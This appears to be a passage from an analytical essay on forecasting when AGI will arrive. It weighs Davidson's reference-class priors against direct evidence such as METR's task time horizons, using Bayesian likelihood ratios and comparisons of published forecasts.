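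Robin Hanson feared that the method leaves out too many important details, and said he would trust such a simple model more for the median wait than for the chance of an early arrival. The forecast for 2036 is a chance of early arrival, since the central estimate puts the median wait at 299 years.

The forecast can depend heavily on the spread of the distribution, even when the median stays the same. Davidson's distribution has a median of 299 years and gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the same median gives 0.2% if about two-thirds of its probability lies between 180 and 490 years, and 2.8% if the same share lies within a factor of five of the median.

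The drop to 0.2% is much larger than the factor-of-two change that Davidson expects from using other distributions. But the narrow curve assumes that we know the duration to within a factor of about 1.6, and none of the four reference classes justifies that much confidence. Hanson's objection would be much stronger if there were a close comparison, such as twenty similar projects that had all taken about 300 years.

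In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson discusses a related worry, that AI research isn't a series of identical trials. One of his answers is to start counting later, once success had become possible. Starting in 1966 instead of 1956 raises the central forecast only from 2.6% to 2.7%. A commenter on Epoch AI's explainer called the first-trial probability useless because no clear first trial exists. That is a fair objection to the term's literal meaning, but a forecaster can set the same number by judging the chance of success within a century.

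In a later online discussion about a prize for changing a funder's mind on AI, one critic argued that all three reviews were strongly negative. The critic said that anyone who agreed with them would not use Davidson's reasoning to guide decisions in the way its supporters recommended. Davidson answered that the quoted passages concerned precision and the use of a single measure, not whether the estimate was too high or too low. Halpern had written that, if the goal was a single estimate, this one was probably as reasonable as any other.

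Both sides have a point, because they were judging different things. The quoted reviews contain no rival number, so they give little reason to raise or lower the forecast. But Halpern mainly objected to using the forecast to make decisions, and Hanson doubted the part of the distribution that matters for 2036. Those are substantial objections for a funder deciding what to do before then.

### Reporting a forecast that readers can change

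Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. The contrast matters for AGI forecasts because readers who disagree about a reference class's relevance need to find its weight before they can change it.

Open Philanthropy's summary lists each reference class with the forecast it implies and describes the weights as "most", "some", "little" and "least". These words show the order of the weights, but a reader can't tell whether "most" means 40% or 80%. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* makes a similar criticism of a forecast by Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, who drew on several technical reports. It recommends stating how much weight each source received, in numbers or in words. Six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's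 summary table concerned Open Philanthropy's own analyses, which may matter when judging how independent the sources are.

Numerical weights can be useful even if they are inaccurate. A forecaster could publish the first four columns of this table and let readers fill in the last.

| First-trial probability | Chance, judged in 1956, of no AGI by end of 2026 | AGI by end of 2036, if none by end of 2026 | Forecaster's initial weight | Reader's initial weight |
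|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 59% | 5.6% | 25% | 50% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 2.6% | 50% | 25% |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 0.9% | 25% | 25% |
| **Combined forecast** | | | **2.7%** | **3.3%** |

The combined forecast is calculated by updating the weights with the second column, as in the three-class mixture, and then averaging the third column using those weights. The reader has doubled the weight on 1/100 and halved the weight on 1/300, which raises the forecast by 0.6 points. Most of the two people's disagreement about weights makes little practical difference.

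The forecaster should also explain which class each value comes from, how many past cases that class contains and why they resemble AGI. Naming the classes left out, with reasons, lets a reader add one back. The definition of a trial and the start date belong beside the table, because changing either would change every row. Saying whether the weights already allow for complexity or for the long wait since 1956 helps readers avoid correcting for either twice.

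Davidson published an interactive tool that recalculates the forecast when readers enter their own settings, such as a different first-trial probability or mix of trial definitions. But the reference classes are combined before the first-trial probability goes into the tool, so a reader who wants to give mathematical conjectures more weight has to work out a new probability by hand.

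## How much reference classes should count beside direct evidence

Davidson deliberately left evidence from AI systems out of his forecast, so the person who went into isolation in 1956 would give the same answer whether AI was proving famous theorems or failing at arithmetic. He accepts that such evidence could change the result. His example is someone who believes we can measure how far away AGI is and how fast we are approaching it, and whose measurements justify a very low forecast. In late 2026, most available measurements favour a much higher forecast than Davidson's.

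Reference classes help most when nobody can tell how far a project has got. Someone planning a railway tunnel has little evidence of how long it will take except how long other tunnels took. Once engineers have dug nine-tenths of it and know how many metres they dig each week, the other tunnels matter much less, though they still show how often the last stretch goes wrong. AI researchers have some idea how fast they are progressing, but they disagree about how much progress AGI requires.

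### Updating the estimate with odds

A forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 3% means odds of 3 to 97. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI takes longer.

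A starting point of 3% is reasonable, since Davidson's central setting gives 2.6% and the three-class mixture gave 3.2%. Raising that to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, requires a likelihood ratio of (1/3) ÷ (3/97), which is about 11.

| Forecast for AGI by end of 2036 | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 3% | Highest probability of the evidence if AGI takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 9.3% |
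| 50% | 32 | 3.1% |
| 80% | 129 | 0.8% |

The last column assumes that the evidence was certain to appear if AGI arrives by 2036. Any doubt about that lowers the figures. Someone who raises their probability of AGI by 2036 from 3% to 50% must therefore believe that if AGI were more than ten years away, AI would have at most a 3.1% chance of looking as advanced as it does now.

Some forecasters average the two kinds of forecast instead. Suppose someone gives a 20% weight to the 3% from reference classes and an 80% weight to a 60% forecast from recent trends. The average is 48.6%, and it would be 48.2% if the classes had given 1%, so judgements about the classes' relevance hardly affect the result. But averaging treats the 3% as a competing forecast based on the same evidence, when it was made without the direct evidence.

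Updating on direct evidence with Bayes' rule can make judgements about the relevance of reference classes matter more. Without direct evidence, first-trial probabilities of 1/1000 and 1/100 give forecasts of 0.9% and 5.6%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 32 raises these forecasts to 23% and 65%. The choice of class becomes unimportant only with much stronger evidence, such as a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which gives forecasts of 90% and 98%.

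### What METR measures

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating each AI system's chance of success to task length. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve shows a 50% chance of success.

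*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, already found growth at about that rate, up from threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending, but this had not happened by November 2026.

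The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and much cognitive work has no such answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks were unrealistic, as METR had acknowledged. A computer scored every task, which left little room for open-ended work or value judgements. No task involved working with or competing against other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

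METR has since added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

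OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, with large differences between kinds of work. The 50% horizon for such tasks is therefore near three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Ninefold growth takes 11 months at METR's doubling time, so if both kinds of task improve equally fast, real research work is only about a year behind METR's tasks. That gap hardly affects a forecast for 2036.

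AI's performance on METR's tasks and on other cognitive work may not improve equally fast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, but if the gap is growing, METR's measurements would be a poor guide to when AI could do the rest of cognitive work.

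### Is the evidence strong enough?

The reference classes put a lot of probability on very distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the median remaining wait is 369 years. If AGI were centuries away, it would be very surprising to see AI complete a day of skilled software work, let alone settle hundreds of open mathematical problems within weeks. This is a good reason to think the likelihood ratio is large.

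However, ruling out the distant dates isn't enough to make AGI likely by 2036. The same setting gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and a 5.8% chance of AGI between 2037 and 2060. If the evidence rules out every date after 2060 but fits all the earlier dates equally well, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises only to 31%. To get above 50%, the forecaster also needs evidence that favours arrival by 2036 over arrival between 2037 and 2060. If improvement this fast is three times as likely in the first case as in the second, the forecast becomes 58%.

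The measurements could also be misleading. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 129 if AI's performance on measured tasks is a good guide to cognitive work in general. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance it's a bad guide, in which case AI would look just as impressive even if AGI were decades away. The overall ratio then falls to about 9, and the forecast falls from 80% to 22%. Even a 1% chance of a bad guide lowers the forecast to 64%.

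There has been at least one false alarm. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion at a game many people had considered a test of intelligence, and AGI did not follow within ten years. The evidence in 2026 covers far more kinds of work than chess, so another false alarm is less likely. Still, most of the fastest progress has been on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that began around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks harder to check.

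The evidence that most favours an early date is that AI may be speeding up its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that progress there, measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

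Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's researchers disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who hasn't seen it should use a smaller likelihood ratio than someone who has.

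In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) nevertheless says the report made him update strongly towards AI soon automating all AI research. He had underestimated both how good AI was at such research and how fast it was improving. He updated only moderately towards automated research then continuing to accelerate. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, although a doubling of the pace rules out the view that such a shortage would stop AI labour from helping much.

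In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the November updates but argues that people should have made many of them months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. A forecaster who had already taken those statements into account should multiply the odds only by what METR's report added, because multiplying by the full strength of both would count much of the evidence twice.

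A likelihood ratio of 11 seems easy to justify, and 32 is defensible. A ratio of 129 implies less than a 1% chance that AI would look this capable if AGI were more than ten years away. That is hard to accept while models still do badly on tasks that need judgement, unless one strongly trusts the evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

### Trends also require a relevance judgement

Extrapolating a trend still raises the reference class problem, because it treats the measured past as a reference class for the future and the measured tasks as representative of the remaining work. A forecaster must also decide how far the trend has to go to reach AGI.

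Members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, have used METR's trend to predict when there will be an AI that companies would value more for coding than all their human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required, measured at 80% success, from three years to one. That adjustment was as subjective as any relevance weight. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be.

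If some finite horizon is enough and the trend holds, its exact length has little effect on the forecast date. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at the current rate, so the trend would get there in autumn 2028. It would reach a hundred working years in autumn 2030. These dates are for 50% success, and requiring a higher success rate would delay them.

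Choosing which part of the past to extrapolate can matter as much. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was seven months, and at that rate the same two milestones would arrive in mid-2030 and in 2034. Technical choices in the analysis have smaller effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At the current rate, that is about five weeks of progress.

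One can also extrapolate several trends, much as Davidson used several classes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did this to forecast when AI researchers would be so good that a company would rather have only them than only the best human researchers. It extrapolated, among other things, the research judgement of AI systems, the speed-up that staff reported, and the share of tasks that Anthropic had automated. The resulting dates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods are closely related, because they rely on the same short period of progress and several use data from the same company. Counting each one as a separate class would exaggerate how much evidence their agreement provides.

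### How forecasters have weighed the two

Epoch AI compared ten published forecasts in a literature review whose figures date from around 2022. Five came from explicit models, and the researchers rated how much they trusted each model. Some forecasts were for AGI and others for AI with transformative effects, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Main basis | Chance by 2050 | Median date | Epoch AI's weight |
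|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power and AI progress | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Reference classes and past effort | 11% | After 2100 | 28% |
| Phase transitions | History of economic growth | 8% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Insights | Rate of past discoveries in AI | 8% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress in scanning and computing | 25% | 2064 | 3% |

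The two models based on detailed technical trends gave much earlier dates than the three outside-view models. Epoch AI thinks this is mostly because the outside-view models put a lot of probability several centuries ahead, probably on futures where AGI needs breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. The trend-based models extrapolated inputs that researchers already understood.

The weights add up to 53% for the two technical models and 47% for the outside-view ones, but individual researchers disagreed. One gave Davidson's model 50% and another 8%. People who forecast by judgement rather than with an explicit model gave median dates between 2039 and 2060. One such group, the forecasting team Samotsvety, had recently moved its dates much earlier, largely because its members shifted from outside-view models to inside-view ones.

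Recent forecasts still differ widely, and likelihood ratios make them easier to compare. If a forecaster's median date for AGI is 2050 and the yearly chance is constant from the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 25%. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 11.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Trends such as METR's suggest that AI will reach human level around the early end of this range. The post leaves a 25% chance of a date after 2045 partly because of the outside view and partly because it could be wrong about everything. Its forecast for 2036 is slightly above 50%, so reaching it from 3% requires a likelihood ratio somewhat above 32.

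Lifland and colleagues give the direct evidence far more weight. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Davidson's central setting gives a 0.27% chance that AGI arrives in 2027 if it hasn't by the end of 2026. Raising that to 35% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, and raising it to 65% requires a ratio of nearly 700. thezvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

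### What the classes can still contribute

Trends can break for reasons the measurements don't show. Astral Codex Ten mentions a possible worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, and thezvi mentions that companies or governments might deliberately slow development. The completion times of the technologies in Davidson's main class already include delays from shortages, politics and other interruptions, but someone extrapolating a trend has to add such delays separately.

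The last steps may also be slow, because companies can most easily train AI on tasks where success is quick to check. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If the remaining tasks are mostly like this, progress towards AGI could slow while scores on measured tasks keep rising.

Forecasters' recent overconfidence supports a wide range of dates for AGI, including early ones, but gives no reason to move the whole forecast later. In August 2026, even the fastest of the AI Futures Project's modelled forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report less than three months later. The group had been overconfident that progress would be slower. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters made the same error over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters,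 who are known for starting from base rates, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18.

The best reason to give the classes little influence is that they describe research done by people. If AI takes over much of the research, a calendar year may contain far more progress than a year did for the 11 technologies. The formula can allow for this. If N = 300 and research runs at twice the usual speed, the next ten years count as 20, which raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 2.6% to 5.1%. At ten times the usual speed, the chance is 21%. A forecaster who makes this adjustment has already used the evidence that AI is speeding up research, and should leave it out of the likelihood ratio.
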